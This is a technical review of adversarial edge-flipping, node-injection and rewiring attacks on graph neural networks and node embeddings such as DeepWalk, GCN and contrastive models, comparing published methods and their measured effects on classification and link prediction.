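DeepWalk's training loss contains no labels, so an attacker can raise that loss without them. Bojchevski and Günnemann released such an attack in September 2018, in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings*.

The main obstacle was randomness. DeepWalk takes many random walks along the edges and gives similar embeddings to nodes that often occur close together in a walk. Flipping an edge changes which walks are possible, and an attacker can't differentiate through that random process. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided it with a result by Qiu and colleagues, who had proved that DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix that depends only on the graph:

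M̃ = log( max(M, 1) ), where M = vol(A)/(T b) × ( P + P² + … + P^T ) D^(−1) and P = D^(−1) A

Here D contains each node's link count, excluding self-loops, and vol(A) is the sum of these counts. T is the window, the largest number of steps apart two nodes can be and still count as close, and b is a training setting. An entry of M is large if a random walk often gets from one node to the other within T steps, after adjusting for how well connected the second node is.

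Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. An embedding with K numbers per node can keep only the K largest patterns of M̃. The loss of the best possible embedding is therefore the size of everything it discards:

L = √( σ(K+1)² + σ(K+2)² + … + σ(N)² )

where σ(1), σ(2) and so on are the singular values in decreasing order. This removes the inner level of the poisoning problem. The formula already assumes that DeepWalk has found the best embedding for the altered graph, so the attacker never has to train one.

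### Estimating the effect of a flip from eigenvalues

Recomputing the singular values for every candidate flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate them from the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u that satisfy

A u = λ D u

An eigenvector gives each node a number, and the attacker computes all of them once, on the clean graph. Flipping the edge between nodes i and j then changes each eigenvalue by approximately

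Δλ = Δw × ( 2 u(i) u(j) − λ ( u(i)² + u(j)² ) )

where Δw is +1 for adding the edge and −1 for deleting it. (The formula assumes that each eigenvector is scaled so that uᵀDu = 1.)

Suppose a 50-edge graph has two equal groups of nodes, with 24 edges inside each group and two between them. One eigenvector is then roughly +0.1 for every node in one group and −0.1 for every node in the other, with an eigenvalue of about 0.92. Adding an edge between the groups changes that eigenvalue by −0.02 − 0.92 × 0.02, or about −0.038. Adding an edge inside a group changes it by 0.02 − 0.92 × 0.02, which is less than 0.002. The attacker can therefore tell the two kinds of edge apart without knowing any node's class. Under homophily, such groups tend to match the classes, which helps explain how an attack without labels can still harm classification.

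To score a flip, the attacker updates every eigenvalue and computes λ + λ² + … + λ^T for each. The absolute value of this sum, divided by the smallest number of links any node has, is an upper bound on a singular value. The attacker then drops the K largest bounds and combines the rest as in the formula for L. This estimate ignores the logarithm in M̃, because Bojchevski and Günnemann knew of no way to get the singular values of M̃ from those of M.

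They checked the estimate on 20,000 random flips with K = 32. Its correlation with the true loss was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based version. Estimating the effect of a whole flip worked much better than using the gradient, as it did for Nettack. Unlike Nettack, this attack scores its candidates once and makes all the best flips together. Recomputing the eigenvalues as flips were made brought no benefit.

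### Damage to classification

Bojchevski and Günnemann used classification only as a measure of embedding quality, not as the attack's goal. Their 2018 preprint reports that adding 1.5% of the edges on PolBlogs cut classification performance by 10%. The 2019 conference version reports a drop of more than 23% from adding 6%.

The preprint's percentages seem to be too low by a factor of four. It gives 250 flips as 0.8% of the edges in its Cora graph, but that graph is Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, so 250 flips are about 3.1%. Both PolBlogs figures may therefore refer to about 1,000 added edges, although that would not explain the difference in damage.

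The attack also transferred to a GCN, but unevenly. Deleting 250 edges from Cora-ML lowered the GCN's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 3.3%, while deleting 500 lowered it by 2.3%. On Citeseer the drops were 2.2% and 8.6%. In the conference version, one of the simple baselines lowered the GCN's score on Cora-ML by 6.3% with 250 flips, almost twice as much as the attack did. These results are weak evidence that an attacker without labels can damage a GCN by deleting edges chosen for DeepWalk.

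### One target brings the labels back

Bojchevski and Günnemann also designed a version that targets one node, and it needs labels. The attacker first trains a classifier on the clean embeddings. For each possible flip at the target, the attacker estimates the target's new embedding, which requires the changes in the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. The classifier turns that embedding into class probabilities, and the attacker uses these and the true class to compute the target's classification margin. The attacker then chooses the flips that give the lowest margins.

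With a budget of the target's degree plus 3, this attack caused 77.89% of nodes to be misclassified on average, compared with 33.64% for random flips. The attack needs labels because the overall damage to the embeddings is a poor guide to whether one prediction will change. A flip may move the target's embedding a long way within its class, or a short way across a boundary. To tell these cases apart, the attacker has to know where the classifier's boundaries are and which side is correct.

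These percentages aren't comparable with Nettack's results on DeepWalk, where only 2% of the Cora-ML targets were still classified correctly, because the targets were chosen differently. Nettack's were a sample of nodes that its surrogate had classified correctly, while Bojchevski and Günnemann treated every node as a possible target.

Their third version attacks link prediction, in which a model predicts which nodes are or will be linked. The attack needs no class labels, because the edges themselves are the right answers. On Cora-ML, flipping around 3% of the edges lowered performance by almost 10%, even though the attacker couldn't flip the node pairs being tested.

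### Sun and colleagues, and the order of publication

A second attack without class labels, from October 2018, also targeted link prediction. In *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepWalk and a similar method, LINE. They also started from the factorised matrix, but used gradients. The slope of the error is zero at the best factorisation, and differentiating that condition shows how each embedding moves when an entry of the matrix changes. The attack lets edges take values between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, then flips the edges whose values have moved closest to the opposite state. For simplicity, it treats the link counts as constant.

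To make two people in a social network look more similar, the attack mostly linked each of them to the other's neighbours. A simple baseline that linked them to nearby nodes with high personalised PageRank did about as well. The attack was only about as good as adding random edges at making the DeepWalk embeddings of two Cora papers less similar. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the attack would damage node classification.

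Both preprints came out before the meta-gradient attack's preprint of February 2019, so attacks without labels are not a later refinement of the three supervised ones. In 2018 Bojchevski and Günnemann could cite only Nettack and RL-S2V as earlier attacks on graph neural networks, while their 2019 conference version also cites the meta-gradient attack. Nettack's tests from May 2018 had already shown that edges chosen with a GCN surrogate also made DeepWalk misclassify nodes, but each preprint says that nobody had yet studied the robustness of such embeddings.

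### GF-Attack

*A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, released in August 2019, extended the idea to GCNs. Its attack, called GF-Attack, targets the graph filter, the matrix that mixes each node's features with those of nearby nodes. For a GCN with K layers it looks for the flip that maximises

Σ (λ(i) + 1)^(2K) × Σ ‖u(i)ᵀ X‖²

where λ(i) and u(i) are eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the normalised adjacency matrix. Both sums cover the part of the filter that a low-rank approximation would leave out, which in the experiments was the 128 smallest eigenvalues. The first sum measures how large that part is, and the second how strongly the features depend on it. Nothing in the formula refers to a class or a prediction.

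As the algorithm is written, the features have almost no influence on which flip the attack chooses, although the paper presents their use as an advantage over Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack. The algorithm computes the eigenvectors once and updates only the eigenvalues for each candidate flip, so the second sum is the same for every flip.

GF-Attack uses its target only to restrict the choice of edges. It scores each possible edge at the target by the damage to the filter for the whole graph, not by whether the target changes class. Scoring edges this way avoids the need for the labels that Bojchevski and Günnemann used to attack a single node, but it is also a reason to expect less precise attacks.

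The best measurements come from an extended version, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021), which uses one loss for every victim. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost after one flip per target.

| Attack | Cora, retrained | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, retrained | Citeseer, fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
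| Random | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| RL-S2V | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Targeted DeepWalk attack | 3.9 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| GF-Attack | 5.6 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 4.1 |

Chang and colleagues describe all these attacks as working without labels or predictions. However, the targeted DeepWalk attack is the one by Bojchevski and Günnemann that uses a trained classifier and the true class, and RL-S2V learns from the victim's predictions. ("Restricted black-box" has two meanings here: Dai and colleagues allow queries on some nodes, while Chang and colleagues allow none.)

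GF-Attack beat two attacks that had more information, but neither was a strong baseline on a GCN. One was designed for DeepWalk, and the other had only deleted edges in its original node experiments. The natural comparison was with Nettack, which plans its flips on a simplified GCN, but Chang and colleagues left it out because it uses labels. Their results therefore can't show how much an attacker loses by having no labels.

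### CLGA and contrastive learning

Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison with supervised attacks. Their attack, CLGA, targets graph contrastive learning, which trains a GCN to produce embeddings without labels. Training makes two random variants of the graph, called views, by dropping some edges and hiding some features. The GCN then learns to give each node similar embeddings in both views, and different embeddings from those of all other nodes. The loss for node i is

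ℓ(i) = −ln [ e^(s(i,i′)/τ) / ( e^(s(i,i′)/τ) + Σ ( e^(s(i,j)/τ) + e^(s(i,j′)/τ) ) ) ], summed over j ≠ i

where i and i′ are the same node in the two views, s is the similarity of two embeddings, and τ is a constant.

CLGA raises this loss one flip at a time. It trains the contrastive model on the current graph, computes the gradient for every edge in both views, and adds the two gradients. The views differ at random, and if only one has dropped an edge, the gradient for that edge tends to be positive in that view and negative in the other, because training pulls the views together. Adding the gradients mostly cancels this effect. CLGA also sums over several random pairs of views, then flips the edge with the largest total gradient in the direction that raises the loss, and retrains.

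Zhang and colleagues call these values meta-gradients, but their formula holds the trained weights fixed. In that respect CLGA is closer to Zügner and Günnemann's first-order attack than to Meta-Self.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two retrained victims: a contrastive model followed by a simple classifier, and an ordinary GCN. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The DeepWalk attack is Bojchevski and Günnemann's general version, which uses no labels.

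| Victim, data and budget | Meta-gradient attack | DICE | DeepWalk attack | CLGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, Cora, 5% | 69.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.9 |
| Contrastive, Cora, 10% | 61.7 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 68.1 |
| Contrastive, Citeseer, 5% | 39.9 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 59.1 |
| Contrastive, Citeseer, 10% | 29.5 | 52.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Contrastive, PolBlogs, 5% | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| Contrastive, PolBlogs, 10% | 80.1 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
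| GCN, Cora, 5% | 73.0 | – | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| GCN, Cora, 10% | 63.3 | – | 79.5 | 76.9 |

The contrastive results on Cora and Citeseer are good evidence that labels help an attack. CLGA, which uses no labels, had the better-matched surrogate there because it was the same kind of model as the victim, while the meta-gradient attack used a GCN trained for classification. The meta-gradient attack still did more damage, by a wide margin on Citeseer. The GCN results are less informative, because the meta-gradient attack had both the labels and the better-matched surrogate.

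On PolBlogs, by contrast, CLGA outperformed the meta-gradient attack at both budgets. PolBlogs has no word features, so Zhang and colleagues gave each blog 32 random numbers instead, which may have made the GCN surrogate unreliable. DICE, which uses every node's class, outperformed both attacks.

### Using labels against embeddings that have none

Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, tested the reverse case, in which the victim learns its embeddings without labels but the attacker has them. VIKING measures homophily with

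θ = √( Σ h(v)² ), summed over all nodes v

where h(v) is the share of v's neighbours that belong to its class. It samples candidate flips, computes how much each one would lower θ, and makes the best ones. This is similar to DICE, except that VIKING ranks the flips instead of choosing them at random. It doesn't use the embedding method at all.

The comparison with Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack is reasonably fair, because both attacks had the same graph, victims and budget. The table shows the F1 score, in percent, after 1,000 flips (about 12.5% of the number of edges) on Cora-ML.

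| Attack | DeepWalk, edges added | DeepWalk, edges removed | GCN, edges added | GCN, edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Random | 74 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| DeepWalk attack, no labels | 79 | 73 | 77 | 75 |
| VIKING, all labels | 68 | 75 | 73 | 74 |

When removing edges, the attack without labels did slightly better than VIKING on DeepWalk and slightly worse on the GCN. When adding edges, it did worse than random flips. A random new edge usually joins two different classes in a graph with seven of them, so it lowers homophily. The attack's estimated loss seems to favour edges that do little harm to classification, which adds to the problem of lacking labels. Bojchevski and Günnemann had also noticed some difficulty with additions, and got better results by adding a surplus of random edges and then choosing which to remove.

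VIKING's labels include those of the test nodes, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so Gupta and Chakraborty also tested a version with 10% of the labels. It trains a classifier on DeepWalk embeddings to predict the rest, much as Meta-Self uses its surrogate's predictions. They reported that this version did about as well as the full one.

### When labels make an attack stronger

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, labels helped the attacker more as the budget grew. With 1% of Cora's edges changed, the GCN's accuracy was 78.3% after the meta-gradient attack and 78.6% after CLGA, which uses no labels. With 10% changed, accuracy was nearly 14 points lower after the meta-gradient attack than after CLGA.

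Class labels gave a large advantage in attacking classification but almost none in attacking link prediction. For link prediction, Zhang and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a real link above a false one. With 10% of the edges changed, the contrastive model's AUC on Cora was 0.850 after the meta-gradient attack and 0.842 after CLGA. On Citeseer it was 0.854 and 0.861. This difference between tasks would be expected if labels mainly help the attacker target the boundaries between classes.

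More labels don't always make an attack stronger, as results for DICE and the true-label version of the meta-gradient attack showed in 2019. The useful labels seem to be the few needed to train a reasonable surrogate. A cleaner test would change only the loss and keep the surrogate, the search and the budget the same. The comparisons above all change at least two of these four at once, so they can show that labels often help, but not exactly how much.

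### Labels in attacks from 2025 and 2026

In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) present an attack that adds new nodes to the graph and queries the victim model instead of using a surrogate. They argue that a surrogate weakens an attack when the surrogate's structure differs from the victim's.

The attack in *Blackknife* (2026) sends no queries and needs to see only its targets' immediate connections, but it trains a surrogate model on the known labels of a batch of targets. The paper lists this need for observations and labels from many targets as a limitation. The attack works on heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of nodes and links, and rewires a target without changing how many links of each type the target has.

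*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) studies attacks on models that can remove the influence of some of their training data on request. The attacker wants the model to make mistakes on unlabelled nodes after the removal. It doesn't have those nodes' labels, so it uses a surrogate model's predictions instead, as Meta-Self did in 2019.

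## From 2019: relaxed edges, new nodes and larger graphs

The three early attacks have other limits besides their need for labels, and most later attacks removed one of them. Nettack and the meta-gradient attack commit to one whole flip at a time. The meta-gradient attack also needs memory for every possible pair of nodes, which limits it to graphs of about 20,000 nodes. All three attacks change links between existing nodes, although few real attackers can edit other people's links.

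### Edges between 0 and 1

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, replaced whole flips with fractional ones. Their attack keeps a number s between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. Because these numbers are continuous, the attacker can move all of them at once along the gradient:

s ← Π( s − η × ∇f(s) )

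Here f is an attack loss that falls as the model does worse, η is the step size, and Π projects the result back within the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

The projection raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. If the total would still exceed the budget, it subtracts the same amount μ from every value before applying these limits, choosing μ so that the final total equals the budget. Suppose the budget is one flip and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and raising the last to 0 makes the total 1.

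At the end, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and draws 20 random graphs. It discards any that exceed the budget and keeps the remaining graph that causes the most errors. In the example, about 23% of draws would flip both remaining pairs and exceed the budget.

A relaxed attack can raise the values of several edges together and later lower one that has become less useful, so it can partly account for how flips interact. Its weakness is that fractional edges must be converted back to whole ones. In the five-node graph, the loss for t was highest when the link t–a had about half its strength. A relaxed attack could settle on that value, but the final draw must either keep or delete the link, and both choices are worse for the attacker.

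Xu and colleagues changed 5% of the edges in Cora and Citeseer and measured the GCN's error, in percent.

| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Greedy gradient | 25.2 | 34.6 | – | – |
| PGD | 28.0 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Min-max | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |

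The greedy attack is the best comparison for PGD, since both compute their changes against a model with fixed weights. Relaxation raised error by 2.8 percentage points over the greedy attack on Cora and by 1.4 on Citeseer.

The min-max attack targets a victim model that retrains. It alternates between 20 training steps on the current relaxed graph and one PGD step that changes the graph to hurt the model. Each PGD step treats the current weights as fixed, so unlike Meta-Self, the attack never differentiates through training. It still did about as well as Meta-Self, slightly better on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer. But Xu and colleagues warned that the test wasn't quite fair, because the retrained weights came from the alternating procedure itself. Those weights may have been poorly trained, which would itself cause errors. The evidence for relaxation is therefore stronger for evasion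 than for poisoning.

Later papers adapted the method to other goals. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses a version of PGD to look for the fewest edge flips that make the attack succeed, instead of fixing the number of flips in advance.

### Spending a budget on many nodes

The exact choice of loss often matters little in an attack on one node. It matters more in a global attack, which also has to choose which nodes to use its flips on. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) often saw the cross-entropy loss rise on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. The attack was making the model more confident in mistakes it had already made, the weakness of cross-entropy that Peng and Xu later analysed.

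The table compares four losses on a two-class problem. Each entry is the absolute slope of the loss with respect to one node's margin, so the attack focuses more on nodes with higher values.

| Node's margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 (just wrong) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| +0.5 (just right) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
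| +3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images, ignores nodes that the model already misclassifies but treats all the others alike. In the worst case, an attack with this loss uses its whole budget on nodes that the model classifies confidently, without changing any prediction.

Geisler and colleagues proposed the other two losses. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly, and gives more weight to those closer to the decision boundary. They proved that a greedy attack using such a loss causes the most errors possible if the nodes' neighbourhoods don't overlap and a larger margin always takes more edge flips to overcome. Real graphs don't meet these conditions exactly, but on Pubmed a greedy attack using this loss lowered accuracy by twice as much as one using ordinary cross-entropy.

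Masked cross-entropy hardly helped PGD, though. Once the model misclassifies a node, the edges responsible no longer get any gradient. The projection still subtracts μ from them whenever the total exceeds the budget, so the node can end up classified correctly again. The tanh margin, tanh(best wrong score − correct score), avoids this because it still provides a gradient for nodes that are only just misclassified.

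### PR-BCD and the memory problem

Like the meta-gradient attack, PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that such an attack on Pubmed needs around 20 GB of memory. Their figures for storing just one copy of the adjacency matrix show how quickly memory use grows with the size of the graph.

| Graph | Nodes | Every pair stored | Only existing edges stored |
|---|---|---|---|
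| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers 100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) runs PGD on a random sample of pairs, called a block. After each gradient step and projection, it drops the pairs whose values are zero. If more than half of the block still has positive values, it also drops the lowest until half of the block is free. It then draws new pairs to fill the block. After a set number of rounds, the attack stops drawing new pairs, fine-tunes the values it has and samples a graph as PGD does. Apart from what the model itself needs, memory use grows only with the size of the block.

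The search covers only a small fraction of the node pairs in a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), which adapted PR-BCD to a defence, used blocks of a million pairs on the arXiv graph and drew new pairs for 200 rounds. That graph has about 14 billion pairs, so even 200 entirely new blocks would cover only 1.4% of them. The attack can still work because it needs only enough harmful edges, not the best ones. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that the block size barely mattered. On larger graphs a small block weakened the attack, though running it for more rounds helped.

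On Cora-ML, with 10% of the edges changed, PR-BCD cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD cut it to 66.2%. Two greedy attacks lowered it slightly further, to 64.1% and 62.2%. The greedy attacks used masked cross-entropy as their loss, while PGD and PR-BCD used the tanh margin. Relaxation therefore had no clear advantage once each method had a suitable loss, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

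The largest graph that Geisler and colleagues attacked globally was Products, with 2.4 million nodes. Changing about 2% of its edges (more than a million flips) pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the edges. At that size, the main obstacle was the GCN, which took about 30 GB of memory to train.

The attack on Papers 100M targeted single nodes and used a different victim model, PPRGo, which replaces repeated mixing between neighbours with one weighted sum. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps restarting at one node visits each of the others. When the target's incoming links change, a formula gives its new weights directly. The attack needed less than 11 GB of memory and under ten seconds per round. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, it succeeded about 90% of the time.

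These are all white-box evasion results. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) later extended PR-BCD to poisoning.

### SGA uses only the target's surroundings

An attack on one node can ignore most of the graph. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used this in its simplified gradient-based attack (SGA). SGA's surrogate has the same form as Nettack's, so only nodes within two steps can affect the target. SGA extracts this neighbourhood, then adds a few nodes from the wrong class that the surrogate scores highest for the target, so that it can add links as well as delete them. It adds one node for each flip in the budget, choosing those whose links to the target have the largest gradients.

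SGA then flips one edge at a time, using gradients to choose each one. When it links the target to a new node, it adds that node's neighbours to the subgraph, because they are now within two steps of the target.

Li and colleagues also divide the surrogate's scores by 5 before the softmax, to stop overconfident predictions from making the gradient vanish. But the softmax's normalizing sum cancels out of their loss, as it does in Nettack, so dividing by 5 shrinks every gradient equally and doesn't change which edge ranks first. It could help only if numerical rounding turned a tiny probability into zero.

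On Pubmed, SGA took 0.02 seconds per target and Nettack took 39.5, not counting the time to train the surrogate. On Reddit, a graph of 232,965 online posts and 11.7 million links, SGA took about 12 seconds, while Nettack and a version of GradArgmax that considers every pair of nodes both failed.

SGA was about as strong as Nettack despite its smaller search. With a budget equal to the target's degree, a retrained GCN classified 2.1% of the Cora targets correctly after SGA and 2.4% after Nettack. On Reddit, SGA reduced the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 93.6% to 5.4%, but the average post there has about 100 links, which gave the attacker around 100 flips.

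Geisler and colleagues later compared SGA with PR-BCD on the arXiv graph. With a budget equal to a quarter of the target's links, SGA made a fixed GCN misclassify the target 58% of the time, and PR-BCD 92%. PR-BCD had an advantage because it attacked the GCN directly, while SGA relied on a surrogate model. When the victim was the same type of model as the surrogate, the gap narrowed to 83% against 91%. They suggested that limiting flips to a subgraph somewhat weakens SGA.

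### NIPA adds fake nodes

Creating accounts on a social network is easier than changing links between existing members, which requires breaking into their accounts or persuading them to act. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents NIPA, a global poisoning attack that adds fake nodes and leaves the original links unchanged. The attacker still has to get some real members to accept links from the fake ones. The idea was slightly older, since Ma and colleagues had already cited a 2018 paper on fake nodes.

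NIPA extends RL-S2V's method of splitting each action into smaller choices. It picks a fake node, then a node to link it to, then a class label for the fake node, using a separate Q-function for each choice. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML, scoring every combination would take about 556,000 evaluations, while scoring the three choices in turn takes about 2,900. The attacker trains its own copy of the classifier and, after every step, gets a reward of +1 if that copy's accuracy falls and −1 if it doesn't. RL-S2V gives a reward only at the end.

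The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, after adding fake nodes equal to 1% or 10% of the number of real nodes. FGA is a gradient attack that Sun and colleagues adapted to fake nodes.

| Attack | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | Cora-ML, 1% | Cora-ML, 10% | Pubmed, 1% | Pubmed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 77.3 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Random links and labels | 75.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 77.0 |
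| FGA, random labels | 71.3 | 66.9 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| NIPA, random labels | 71.9 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 72.1 | 84.1 | 70.4 |
| NIPA | 70.1 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 69.8 | 82.4 | 69.0 |

NIPA did the most damage in every column. The fake nodes join the training set with their labels, and only 10% of the real nodes are used for training, so at the 10% level half of the training labels are fake. This helps explain why random links and labels lowered accuracy by nearly ten points on Cora-ML. The setup also assumes an owner who accepts labels from new accounts.

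The fake nodes would also be easy to spot. Sun and colleagues gave each one the average features of the real nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In Cora-ML, a real paper's features are mostly zeros, with ones for the words it contains, so noise of that size would stand out. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also questioned whether this way of making features was practical.

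Sun and colleagues didn't compare NIPA with Nettack or RL-S2V, because those attacks change links between existing nodes. The NIPA results therefore can't show how much less effective an attacker is when using fake accounts instead of changing existing links.

Injection attacks have since become a separate line of research, mostly aimed at chosen targets. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026) describes an attack that first links every fake node to the target. Its learned policy chooses further links only if the budget allows more than one link per fake node.

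### ReWatt moves links

Ma and colleagues tried to make changes to existing links less noticeable. Their attack, ReWatt, deletes a link from node u to node v and links u to a node w that was two steps away. Each rewiring preserves the total number of links and the degree of u, but v loses a link and w gains one. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* incorrectly describes the rewiring as preserving the degrees of all the nodes.

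Rewiring disturbs a graph's overall shape less than adding and deleting edges does. Ma and colleagues compared the two on the graphs that ReWatt had successfully attacked in one Reddit dataset. These graphs had an average of 2.6 separate pieces originally, 3.0 after rewiring, and 5.2 after the same number of ordinary additions and deletions.

The task was to classify whole graphs rather than nodes, so it is more relevant to RL-S2V's component-counting experiment than to its citation networks. The table gives the percentage of graphs whose predicted class changed. Because each rewiring changes two links, RL-S2V was allowed two link changes for every rewiring.

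| Dataset and attack | 1 rewiring | 2 rewirings | 3 rewirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 12 classes: ReWatt | 14.4 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| Reddit, 12 classes: RL-S2V | 9.5 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Reddit, 5 classes: ReWatt | 9.0 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Reddit, 5 classes: RL-S2V | 4.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| IMDB: ReWatt | 23.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| IMDB: RL-S2V | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

ReWatt was clearly ahead only on IMDB, where RL-S2V did worse with six changes than with four, which suggests that RL-S2V hadn't trained well. On the five-class Reddit data, the two attacks tied at the larger budgets, and the gap at the smallest budget was four or five graphs out of about 100 in the test set. Part of ReWatt's lead may come from receiving a reward after every step. A version that could link u to any node did slightly better on all three datasets at the largest budget, so the two-step rule makes the attack slightly weaker.

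### GOttack shortlists nodes at the edge of the graph

Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, examined which nodes Nettack links its targets to. They described each node by its positions in graphlets, which are connected subgraphs of up to five nodes. There are 73 possible positions, called orbits. Orbit 15 is the end of a chain of five nodes, and orbit 18 is the end of the long arm of a fork. A node whose two most common orbits are 15 and 18 tends to lie at the edge of the graph.

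On Cora, 24% of nodes fit this description, but they received 77% of Nettack's first flips. On PolBlogs they were 9% of nodes and received 97.5%. GOttack therefore considers only these nodes and chooses among them with Nettack's surrogate loss. The pattern was weak on Pubmed, where such nodes were 20% of the graph and received 25% of first flips, and absent on BlogCatalog, a heterophilous social network where they were 3.3% of the graph and received 2.5%.

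With one flip per target, GOttack had the highest success rate in 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and victim, and SGA in 4. The overall rates that Alom and colleagues give, 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, are medians. The means are much closer, at 45.9% for GOttack, 44.8% for Nettack and 46.3% for SGA. Ngo and colleagues have since tested GOttack and Nettack under common conditions.

Alom and colleagues also report that GOttack needs about 55% of the time of its fastest competitor. That ratio fits only the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, where GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack 917. Three other attacks were faster than both on that graph, finishing in 223 to 336 seconds. GOttack was slightly slower than Nettack on Pubmed. The shortlist saves time on some graphs, but it is hard to call it a general improvement in speed or strength.

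### One meta-gradient for link prediction

*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) attacks the variational graph auto-encoder, which learns a probability distribution over embeddings for each node and predicts links from them. The attacker trains a surrogate of the same kind and computes its loss on the target link in every training round. It then differentiates the sum of these losses with respect to the edges and makes the edge flips with the largest gradients until the budget runs out.

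This attack needs only one training run for its whole budget of flips, whereas Zügner and Günnemann needed a new run for each flip. With a single run, the attack can't adjust later flips to the effects of earlier ones.

The experiments tested whether the attack could hide an existing link or make the model predict a false one, with 20 attempts in each setting. With 1% of the links changed, the attack hid the target link in 40–45% of attempts, compared with 35–40% for an earlier meta-gradient attack. The gap was two attempts on Cora, one on Citeseer and none on Pubmed. The attack made the model predict a false link in 90–100% of attempts, compared with 60–65% for the earlier attack. This near-perfect rate is hard to interpret because the published algorithm does not stop the attacker from adding the target link to the training graph, which Bojchevski and Günnemann had ruled out in their own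 link-prediction attack.

### Graphs whose nodes are texts

Many newer models keep each node's full text instead of reducing it to a list of words, and some process it with a language model. This makes PGD, PR-BCD and SGA harder to use, because they need gradients from the victim or from a surrogate that behaves like it, and a GCN is unlikely to behave like a language model. Companies also often offer language models only through an online interface that returns answers but no gradients.

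*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack on such text graphs meant to work against both graph neural networks and language models without access to their internals. The two kinds of model represent the graph very differently, so flips chosen for one may not fool the other. The attacker can now also change the text as well as the links.

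## Why the changed edges do damage, and how defences answered

At the end of their 2019 paper, Zügner and Günnemann left open the question of why the edges their attack changes are so harmful. An answer could let attackers skip the computationally demanding meta-gradients and help defenders find and remove the harmful edges. Most defences rely on a partial answer, usually a pattern in the edges that one particular attack tends to change.

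### What the meta-gradient attack changes

The table sorts Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML by type and by whether the two papers have the same class.

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About 87% of the changes weaken homophily, either by linking papers from different classes or by separating papers from the same class. Random changes would produce a similar table, so these figures alone don't explain the damage. Of the edges Meta-Self added, 88% joined different classes. Two papers picked at random from Cora-ML would differ in class 86% of the time if its seven classes were equally large, and somewhat less often if they were unequal. Of the edges Meta-Self deleted, 80% were within a class, compared with 81% of all edges in the closely related Cora graph. The changes are clearly skewed only towards adding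 edges, which accounts for four fifths of them.

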